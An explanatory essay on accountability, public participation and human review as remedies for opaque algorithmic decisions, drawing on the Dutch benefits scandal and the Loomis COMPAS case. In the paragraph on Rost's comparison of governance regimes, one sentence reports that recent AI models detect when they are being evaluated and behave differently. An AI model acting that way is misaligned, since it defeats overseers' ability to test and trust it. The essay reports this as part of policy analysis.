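# Accountable AI, Democratic AI and the Human in the Loop: Remedies for Opaque Algorithmic Decisions and Their Critics

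## Opaque decision systems and the three proposed remedies

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or gives a score or recommendation to someone who does. Judges consult these systems when sentencing offenders, employers use them to sort job applications, lenders to set credit terms, and welfare offices to look for fraud. Many are opaque, meaning that the people they affect, the officials who use them and sometimes even their developers cannot know how they reached an output. Lawmakers, companies and researchers commonly propose three remedies. Accountable AI makes someone answerable for the system, democratic AI gives the public a part in shaping it, and a human in the loop puts a person between the output and the decision.

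The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is a well-documented example of the problem. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the tax administration's benefits office. The office ran a risk model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, according to a government answer to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer. Staff then examined the applications it selected. One indicator drew on the applicant's nationality, which the authority found discriminatory. Families could not learn why the office had singled them out. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) recounts that officials said they had no access to the algorithm's inputs and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". It lists bankruptcies and thousands of children in foster care among the consequences.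 The office abandoned the model in July 2020, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later fined the finance minister €2.75 million. By the end of 2025 the state had paid parents more than €1.7 billion in compensation, the government told the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026).

That sum covers the whole affair, so it does not measure the model's own errors. The Dutch process had a human in the loop throughout, and the model did not cut anyone's benefit by itself. According to a report on the staff's work that reached the Eerste Kamer (2024), a staff member handled each selected application and came to a conclusion. The office then paid the amount, adjusted if the conclusion required it.

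Legal scholars had described this kind of problem before the Dutch model first ran. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron treated it as a threat to the old guarantee that the state must give people notice with reasons and a chance to answer before it takes away a benefit or a liberty. Automation can weaken both protections, because the state cannot give reasons that nobody recorded, and a hearing is of little use to a person who does not know what to contest. Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) extended the subject to private firms that rank and score people, and to the secrecy laws that let companies and governments hide their methods.

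### Three kinds of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three causes of opacity that other writers had conflated: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the complexity of models that learn from data. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one cause may not address the others. The philosopher John Danaher reviewed the possible remedies in *What's happening inside the black box?*, a 2016 essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

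Owners who deliberately conceal their systems usually argue either that a rival could copy a valuable method or that people who knew the method could game it by arranging their data to get a better result than they deserve. Danaher thinks secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to remedy, at least in principle, because people created it and can undo it. Legislatures could repeal the laws that protect it, or appoint auditors to examine systems on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine medicines.

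Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are more suspicious of the two reasons for secrecy. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for another person has their own interests and is hard to monitor. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the agency or firm that runs the system as the agent. Secrecy then hides careless or self-serving design as effectively as it protects a trade secret. They propose first disclosing the system's error rates for each social group and type of mistake, because those figures don't help anyone copy or game the system. Strong disparities between groups, or errors mostly in one direction, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the agency or firm would have to rebut.

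Accountability is the natural remedy for secrecy, since a body with the power to demand documents can end it. The report to the Eerste Kamer notes that the Dutch model became public this way, after the Tweede Kamer asked for it. A human reviewer can do much less. If the vendor or the agency keeps the method from staff, the reviewer sees the score but not how it was produced.

Even if a system's owner publishes everything, most people cannot read source code, and Burrell counts this lack of skill as a separate kind of opacity. Danaher passes on some slow solutions: programming lessons in schools, computer scientists who explain their field to the public, and journalists with specialist training. Busuioc and colleagues answer that citizens need not read the material themselves, because lawyers, academics and campaign groups can read it for them and raise the alarm. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*,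 warns that this arrangement gives power to unelected experts whom nobody oversees, many of them from private AI companies. A well-trained reviewer could help the individual by explaining the grounds for a decision in ordinary words. This kind of opacity is the hardest problem for Democratic AI, because the public can hardly steer a system it cannot follow unless someone explains the choice in terms of who gains and who loses.

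Burrell's remaining kind of opacity arises in machine learning. The developer supplies past cases and a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit those cases, whereas in older software a programmer writes the rules. A model may have thousands or millions of parameters, and an engineer with full access to them may still be unable to say why a particular family scored high. Some philosophers reserve the word opacity for this condition; *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, calls it "cognitive mismatch", a gap between the model's mathematics and the forms of reasoning that people can follow. Danaher thinks the only cure is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on such a model.

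Cofone and Strandburg think the literature overstates the difficulty, because an agency can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including what data went into it, what its designers told it to optimise and how often it errs. This is compatible with Danaher's position, which concerns the reason for a single output. That reason may be unobtainable, but anyone with the records can test the quality of the whole system, which is what concerns Cofone and Strandburg. An accountable agency can therefore answer for a complex model's results without being able to explain each one. A reviewer with time and permission can set the score aside and decide from the file. A public body can also make the democratic choice not to use a model that nobody can explain, which requires no technical breakthrough.

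Disclosure may have limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing tools in American state courts to the voluntary commitments of the leading AI laboratories. In the courts, the obstacle is trade secrecy, and forced disclosure would remove most of it. At the laboratories, recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, so even full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not restore oversight. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The six cases are not enough to tell whether more capable systems are harder to govern or just happen to be governed by weaker institutions.

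### Accountable AI

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This meaning is narrower than the word's frequent use as a general term of praise, and it can be checked against facts. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a forced resignation or a veto of the decision. The consequences need only be possible, and a body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a fault and parliament then presses the minister. Without that possibility, Bovens holds, the actor merely provides information.

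Under this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. An agency that publishes its source code informs the public without having to justify anything to anyone in particular.

All of Bovens's elements eventually appeared in the Dutch affair. The benefits office was the actor, and the data protection authority and parliament were forums. The authority questioned the office, judged its conduct and imposed a fine, but it reached its finding only in July 2020, more than seven years after the first monthly run. Accountability in Bovens's sense applies to conduct after the fact. The prospect of a reckoning may make officials careful beforehand, but it did not do so here. The fine was imposed on a minister, so the money came from public funds.

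Rost rates the American regime for medical devices as strong on accountability. By early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Manufacturers supply evidence before a device reaches the market, and a public database collects reports of harm afterwards. Advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. The example shows that an accountability forum can work when devices use machine learning. It does not prove that the same arrangements would work for every kind of model, because most of these devices are narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers can still assess.

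Decision systems, unlike a single government office, usually involve more than one actor. A company develops the system and a court, bank or agency deploys it, so each can blame the other. Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that the software itself cannot be held accountable because it has no legal personality, so the developer must build a system that people can control and the deployer must control it. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on both but never defines accountability.

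People also disagree about what the actor must explain. Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on American open-government law, describes how technology vendors adopted the term "accountability" and narrowed its meaning. One influential scholarly version, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, ties accountability to showing why a feature of a system is necessary and how it serves the policy's goals. A developer can do that while keeping the code secret. Kroll and colleagues favored this version because a published mass of code may tell citizens very little. The essay objects that it leaves the public out altogether. American law makes this easy, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency controls, and a vendor who licenses software to the government often keeps control of the code. One survey that the essay cites counted 157 uses of AI in federal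 agencies, nearly half of which involved commercial suppliers or partnerships with them.

### The human in the loop

"Human in the loop" comes from control engineering. In a remotely operated machine, a sensor measures the machine's position, a controller works out a correction and an actuator moves the machine. The sensor then measures again, completing the loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-workers, possibly one of the earliest of its kind, which extends this loop to a distant person who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

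Writers on algorithmic decisions borrowed the phrase "human in the loop" and have since added "on the loop" and "over the loop". A human in the loop must approve or make each decision that the algorithm informs, so the decision stops if that person does nothing. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene, but the decision goes ahead unless they do. "Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (2020) uses it for a supervisor who can adjust the system's settings or take over when something unexpected happens, which is close to what others call "on the loop". Elsewhere it refers to the people who decide whether the system runs and for what purpose.

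Wilson and colleagues would prefer to drop the "human in the loop" metaphor, because the results of a welfare or sentencing decision don't feed back to the person who made it. An operator steering a robot arm sees it miss and corrects the next movement, but an official who wrongly refuses a benefit may never hear what happened to the family, and so can't learn from the mistake. They also distinguish keeping someone informed, as when a friend keeps you "in the loop", from giving someone control, a difference the phrase blurs.

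The case for a human check rests partly on the failures of systems that lacked one. From 2016 an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' records with their annual tax income, calculated overpayments automatically and left people to prove that they owed nothing. The calculations were often wrong, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in November 2019. Constantino believes that proper human oversight might have prevented the worst of it. This is reasonable, but staff at the Dutch office handled each selected file and still did not prevent the harm there. The value of adding a person therefore depends on what that person can do. Meaningful human involvement, as regulators and researchers usually use the term, requires a reviewer with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different decision. Dutch officials lacked at least the information,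 because they could not see the algorithm's inputs.

### Democratic AI

"Democratic" is the least precise of the three labels. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings. Democratising the use of AI means enabling more people to work with it, for instance through cheap or free products. Democratising its development means enabling a wider range of people to help design and build it. Democratising its profits means spreading the wealth it creates. Democratising its governance means spreading influence over which systems exist, what rules they follow and who may use them.

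A company can do well on the first three without making any decision less opaque. A free chatbot, for example, gives a benefits claimant no say over the model that scores the claim. Only governance addresses opaque decisions directly, and it covers arrangements of very different strength. Developers may use votes from the public when they train a model. An agency may consult residents about a system's rules and then do as it thinks best, or an elected body may hold binding power over whether and how an agency uses a system. The Knight Institute essay favours practical, binding conditions. It proposes that governments write openness and data-sharing into their contracts with vendors, because a public body has the most leverage when it negotiates a contract.

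Pamuk, a political theorist, gives the fullest argument for working at the level of the whole system. Much research on explanation tries to help individuals through counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the result to change. A rejected applicant for a residence permit might learn that they would have been approved with more money in the bank. Defenders point out that counterfactuals require no access to the model, that laypeople understand them and that they show people how to get a better outcome next time. Pamuk grants that a correct counterfactual lets a person achieve more, but she argues that it also gives the system's designer power over that person. The person can follow or ignore the advice but cannot judge whether the rule behind it makes sense. She illustrates the danger with an imagined child-protection system that tells parents how to keep their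 children, because parents in that position would follow almost any instruction.

Her alternative is to justify the system as a whole in language the public can understand. This justification would set out how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and assess that distribution against standards chosen through politics. Citizens could then contest the system together and assign responsibility for it. The proposal avoids the complexity of the model because it concerns what officials chose to build and how they use it, but it is less useful to a person who needs to know quickly why a payment stopped.

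Public participation is also no substitute for accountability. Bovens distinguishes consultation, which lets people contribute views before officials make a decision, from accountability, which requires officials to justify the decision afterwards. A city could consult its residents at length, launch the system they asked for and still have no body that anyone must answer to when it fails.

### The critics' charge and four questions

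Critics of all three remedies complain that the label can satisfy a rule or reassure the public while nobody is able to stop or change the system. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, on the model of greenwashing, when the label is a human in the loop. They note that the safeguards for automated decisions in European law apply only where no human takes part, which creates an incentive to add a nominal reviewer to avoid them. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. The Knight Institute essay records similar doubts about the ethics officers and guidelines that technology companies use to advertise their accountability, and critics of public consultation speak of participation-washing. The complaint is partly factual and may hold for some systems but not others. Wilson and colleagues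 sensibly propose testing a human in the loop by asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. A lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked, but it gives the public no reason to feel reassured.

Four questions extend that test to all three remedies:

1. Who can see how the system works?
2. Who can change its result in a particular case?
3. Who can stop it?
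4. Who bears the consequences of an error?

In the Netherlands, neither the families nor the officials they dealt with could see why the model had selected a file, and the public could not inspect the model until parliament demanded it. Staff could change the result. Families could object, but they had little to argue with because they did not know the reasons. The managers of the benefits office could stop the model, and they ended the monthly runs in November 2019 because they needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. They did not abandon it until the following July, over data protection law. Families bore the consequences of errors for years before they received any compensation. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, describes an imbalance in which the state gained when an accusation was right, the accused bore all the harm when it was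 wrong, and the burden of proof lay with the side that had the least information.

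## A secret risk score in a Wisconsin sentencing court

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, had a risk score from a model he could not inspect, much as staff at the Dutch benefits office had to judge files that such a model had picked out. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider a secret risk score at sentencing if written cautions accompany it and the judge keeps discretion over the sentence.

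### The score and the sentence

Prosecutors believed Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a presentence report on his background, which included an assessment by COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, now operating as Equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide where to place offenders, how to supervise them and what treatment to offer.

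COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to estimate their risk of recidivism, or committing another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk assessment tools, reports that there are 137 questions, including how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs and whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail. The software compares the person with a reference group and produces scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. A score describes how often similar people reoffend but cannot identify which of them will. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warned that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision, would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

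Loomis scored high on all three of the report's scales, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report included a notice to the judge that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

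Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not test the score's accuracy because the formula was secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, while COMPAS based its scores on group data. His third objection was that COMPAS took his sex into account.

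Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it calculated the scores or weighted each factor. According to its published guide, the scores rested largely on criminal history, and Loomis's report listed 21 questions with his answers, including his 12 earlier arrests. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that Northpointe told its journalists the formula included education and employment, but again withheld the calculations. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

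### A warning and a judge in place of disclosure

The court rejected all three claims. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the answers on the form and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. They considered the sentence individualized because the score was only one of several factors. They found that using sex made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

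The justices did restrict how judges use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may count towards a decision on whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not settle that decision, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry these cautions:

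- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
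- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

The ruling therefore left the formula secret and relied on the judge to treat the score with caution, although nobody in the courtroom could see how it was calculated. A warning can make a judge sceptical, but it does not show how far a score is wrong or in which direction. Loomis's judge named his history and his risk score as separate reasons. If the score rests largely on criminal history, as Northpointe's guide indicated, the judge may have counted the same facts twice. But Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from outside analyses that COMPAS does not seem to depend heavily on past crimes. A judge who cannot see the weights cannot tell which account is right, or therefore how much new information the score contains.

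The limits are also hard to enforce. For a defendant whose alternative to probation is prison, deciding whether he can live safely in the community comes close to deciding whether to imprison him. The justices accepted that the score had not been decisive because the judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had not referred to COMPAS. But an appeal court has little besides the judge's own account to show whether a score was decisive. The judge had also sentenced Loomis without most of the cautions, which the supreme court wrote later in the same case.

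Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they used it. She also admitted that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the majority had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

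Under the ruling, only the vendor can see how the system works. A judge can depart from the score in a particular case, and the state can stop using COMPAS. A defendant who suspects that the formula is wrong cannot prove it, and must serve the sentence even if the formula is wrong.

### The dispute over accuracy and race

Less than two months before the ruling, ProPublica published its own test of COMPAS. Its reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they matched the scores to court and jail records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

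| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's summary, Northpointe disputed this, saying the test was informative because it was right more often than a coin flip, and unbiased because it was correct at about the same rate for Black and white defendants. The bottom row supports Northpointe, since a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

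Both sets of figures can be correct because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. In ProPublica's data, the rates were about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. In a simplified example, a score flags 60 per cent of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 people with 500 reoffenders, it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 (40 per cent) of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In a group of 1,000 with 400 reoffenders, it flags 240 reoffenders and 160 (27 per cent) of the 600 who do not. A flag is equally reliable for the judge in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is more likely to be flagged in the first.

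Deciding which kind of equality matters more means deciding who should bear the harm from mistakes, and seeing the formula would not settle that. ProPublica could expose this choice without the formula because it had the scores and the outcomes. But the outcomes were arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes, so some of the difference between the groups may come from policing.

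According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's reporters kept too many reoffenders in their sample, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended, but barely changes the error rates in the top two rows, because those rates are calculated separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

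Critics also questioned whether COMPAS was accurate enough to justify its secrecy. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple formula with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as accurately as COMPAS, which had 137. The two inputs were age and total number of previous convictions (Chicago Policy Review, *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*). Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, without requiring legal training, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants, giving each defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Their predictions were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

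Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results, with people right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. They then also tested people without the feedback that the original volunteers had received after every answer, which judges seldom get. When the task was to predict violent reoffending, which only 11 per cent of the defendants committed, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback but only 60 per cent without it, because they overestimated the danger.

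The 89 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would reoffend violently would have scored about the same. But the algorithms also beat people at ranking defendants by risk, so the experiments don't show that judges would predict as well without any tool. They give much stronger support to the claim that a secret tool is unnecessary. In the original Broward County test, a simple statistical model that Lin and colleagues built from the volunteers' five facts was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS.

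### Replacing the secret formula with a readable one

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that courts should use an interpretable model, one that people can follow from the input to the result. Many researchers instead keep the original model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the original could replace it. If the two models agree in nine cases out of ten, one defendant in ten gets a false account of the decision.

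Rudin finds an example in ProPublica's work. The reporters fitted their own statistical model to the COMPAS scores and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Rudin replies that this does not show that COMPAS uses race. In a simplified model, race can appear to have an effect that the real formula produces from age and criminal record in a more complicated way. Her objection does not apply to the error rates in the table, which ProPublica counted directly.

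Her alternative to COMPAS came from a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which learns a short series of if-then rules from past cases. From the Broward County data it produced this list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
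4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of:

*share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules*

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each extra rule. If the designer sets it at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule corrects at least one case in a hundred, or 70 cases in a set of 7,000. Without the penalty, the program could keep adding rules to fit small peculiarities of the data until nobody could read the list. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large families of them at once. It then proves that no remaining list has a lower value. For the Broward County data, this took less than a minute.

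Rudin reports that the rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of each kind of error on these data. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which introduced the method, also describes a check on whether the rules depended on the particular sample. CORELS produced closely similar lists from ten overlapping portions of the data. Including information about race made little difference to the rules.

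A defendant can use such a list to check whether an error in her record changed her prediction. Suppose a woman of 22 has two recorded offences, one of which is somebody else's. Rule 2 predicts an arrest. Once her lawyer corrects the record, rule 4 applies instead and the prediction changes. With COMPAS she could correct the form but could not tell whether the error had mattered. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so mistakes on the form are a real danger. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

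The list would probably not have lowered Loomis's score. If his 12 earlier arrests counted as prior offences, rule 3 would have predicted another arrest. But his lawyer could have pointed out that this prediction rested entirely on a record the judge had already read, and asked why it should count again. The judge would also have seen that the list ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin says COMPAS ignores it too, and suspects that many judges do not know this.

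A readable rule can still be bad. The list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including one who has never been in trouble, and many people would think that unfair. It takes sex into account, which was one of Loomis's complaints. It also gives only a yes or no, where a judge may want to know the degree of risk. But everyone can see these features and argue about them before a court adopts the rule.

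Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require vendors to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She sees the main obstacle as commercial, since few customers would pay for three rules they could copy from a journal. She suggests that public bodies or charities pay a lump sum for a model and then release it. She accepts that good interpretable models take skill and computing effort to build, and that too broad a ban might drive companies out of fields where they could be useful. Risk scores are a comparatively easy case. Northpointe's own documentation suggests to her that COMPAS is opaque because the company keeps it secret, not because it is too complex to read.

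### Proving that an agency followed a secret rule

Some rules have a better reason to be secret, such as those for choosing which tax returns to audit. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a way for an agency to prove, without publishing its rule, that it fixed the rule in advance and applied it in every case. They call this procedural regularity.

Their method begins with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency feeds a document and a long random number, the opening key, into a mathematical function that produces a short code. It publishes the code immediately and keeps the document and key for later. Nobody can recover the document from the code, and the agency cannot find a different document and key that produce the same code.

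Suppose a state agency scores defendants with a secret rule. Each earlier conviction adds two points, being under 25 adds three, and a total of seven or more is rated "high".

1. In January the agency seals the rule and publishes its code, A. The random key matters here, because without it an outsider could guess likely rules and test each one against the code.
2. In June the agency scores a man of 23 with two earlier convictions. He gets four points for the convictions and three for his age, which makes seven and a rating of "high". The agency publishes code B for his data and code C for the rating.
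3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that lets anyone confirm that the rule inside A, applied to the data inside B, gives the rating inside C, without opening any of the three.
4. If the man goes to court, the judge can order the agency to hand over the rule and the key. Anyone with both can check that they produce code A, so the agency cannot substitute a more respectable rule after the complaint.

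If an official had quietly raised the threshold to eight points for a friend's son with the same record, the agency could not have produced a valid proof that the January rule gave him a lower rating. An outsider can also check that every case refers to code A, which confirms that the agency used one rule for everybody. Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the American visa lottery, in which the government allots 50,000 residence visas partly by chance, and add a way to verify the random draw. The method suits a lottery because applicants mainly worry that somebody has rigged it.

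Loomis wanted to know whether the formula was any good, which a proof of consistent application cannot show. He never claimed that Northpointe had used one formula for him and another for everyone else. In the example, the agency could seal a rule that added five points for everyone from a poor neighbourhood, and all four steps would still work. They would also work if the man's file wrongly listed a conviction, because the proof does not check whether what the agency entered was true. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the first limit, that a decision procedure can be perfectly regular and still be bad policy.

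They do show how an agency could prove somewhat more, such as that a score would have stayed the same if the person's sex had been different, or that the rule uses certain information only for certain purposes. This would have helped in Wisconsin, where the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought that COMPAS counted sex as a risk factor, and the state believed that it only compared men with men and women with women.

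Even this misses most discrimination. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent it, because the causes often lie in society and not in the code. A rule that never mentions race can still treat racial groups very differently if it counts arrests and the police arrest one group more often. Somebody has to examine the results, as ProPublica did. A sealed rule is most useful as evidence for a court or regulator with the power to open it and judge it.

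### What judges do with risk scores

The Wisconsin justices expected judges to disregard a score when other facts contradicted it. They were partly reassured that the Department of Corrections predicted its staff would disagree with such assessments in about 10 per cent of cases. Three field studies looked at how working judges, rather than laboratory volunteers, respond to a score.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences and reoffending in Virginia before and after the state began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of certain felonies. The state introduced the scores in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and judges were free to ignore them. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores.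 The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explained part of this. Young people score high because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often treat youth as a reason for mercy and were lenient with them. The judges evidently had real discretion and used it to pursue a purpose that the score did not measure. That is legitimate in sentencing, but it meant that the scores could not produce the gains in public safety that their supporters had predicted.

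The economist Alex Albright examined bail in Kentucky in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. Albright compared bail decisions before and after the law, and decisions about Black and white defendants with similar scores. Judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white defendants. Overrides were supposed to correct the tool's mistakes, but they became another source of unequal treatment. Because the law made several changes at once, the comparison over time cannot isolate the effect of the score. The comparison between people with similar scores is less open to that objection, though judges may have known things about the defendants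 that the data did not record.

A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They tested the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which courts use at the first hearing after an arrest. It produces three scores for the risks of releasing someone before trial. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in a random selection of cases and decided the others without them. Any systematic difference between the two sets of decisions should come from the tool.

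In the preliminary data, the PSA had almost no overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how people behaved after release. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men it rated as risky.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the trial to test whether the recommendations made the judge's decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, and because the trial had no group of cases that the PSA decided alone. The researchers developed a statistical method that uses the random assignment to overcome both problems. They found that the recommendations did not improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following the PSA automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

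This last result gives the Wisconsin court some support, since the Dane County judge added something the formula lacked. It also raises the question of why the county should supply the scores at all. Together, the studies give little reason either to fear that judges simply obey a risk score or to assume that their discretion will remove its errors and leave its benefits. None of the studies tested COMPAS or the written cautions that the justices ordered, so the safeguard in Loomis remains unproven. The PSA's developers also publish its factors and weights, so the Dane County judge had an advantage that Loomis's judge did not.

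### Risk scores in American courts since Loomis

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the vendor's notice of that ruling, says the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing", though it also quotes the condition that judges use the score properly.

Other states also used such tools. By the time of the ruling, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk and needs assessment, and Washington State required them to consider risk reports where these were available. Congress then made risk assessment central to a federal prison reform, the First Step Act of 2018. California's legislature passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with decisions based on risk assessment, but voters rejected it in a referendum in November 2020, before it took effect. Some opponents wanted to keep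 cash bail, while others feared that the algorithms would be worse.

Rost's 2026 account of sentencing tools still described trade secrecy as the main obstacle, but Idaho's legislature had removed it for pretrial risk tools in 2019. The Idaho law opens the data and records behind those tools to public inspection and prevents vendors from using trade secrecy to withhold information from criminal defendants. It does not cover sentencing.

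## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to test employers' hiring software for bias every year. Employers may keep the software's method secret, whereas Idaho opened its pretrial risk tools to public inspection. An algorithm audit is a structured test of a system against a stated standard, carried out by the system's owner or an outsider. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

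### What an employer must do

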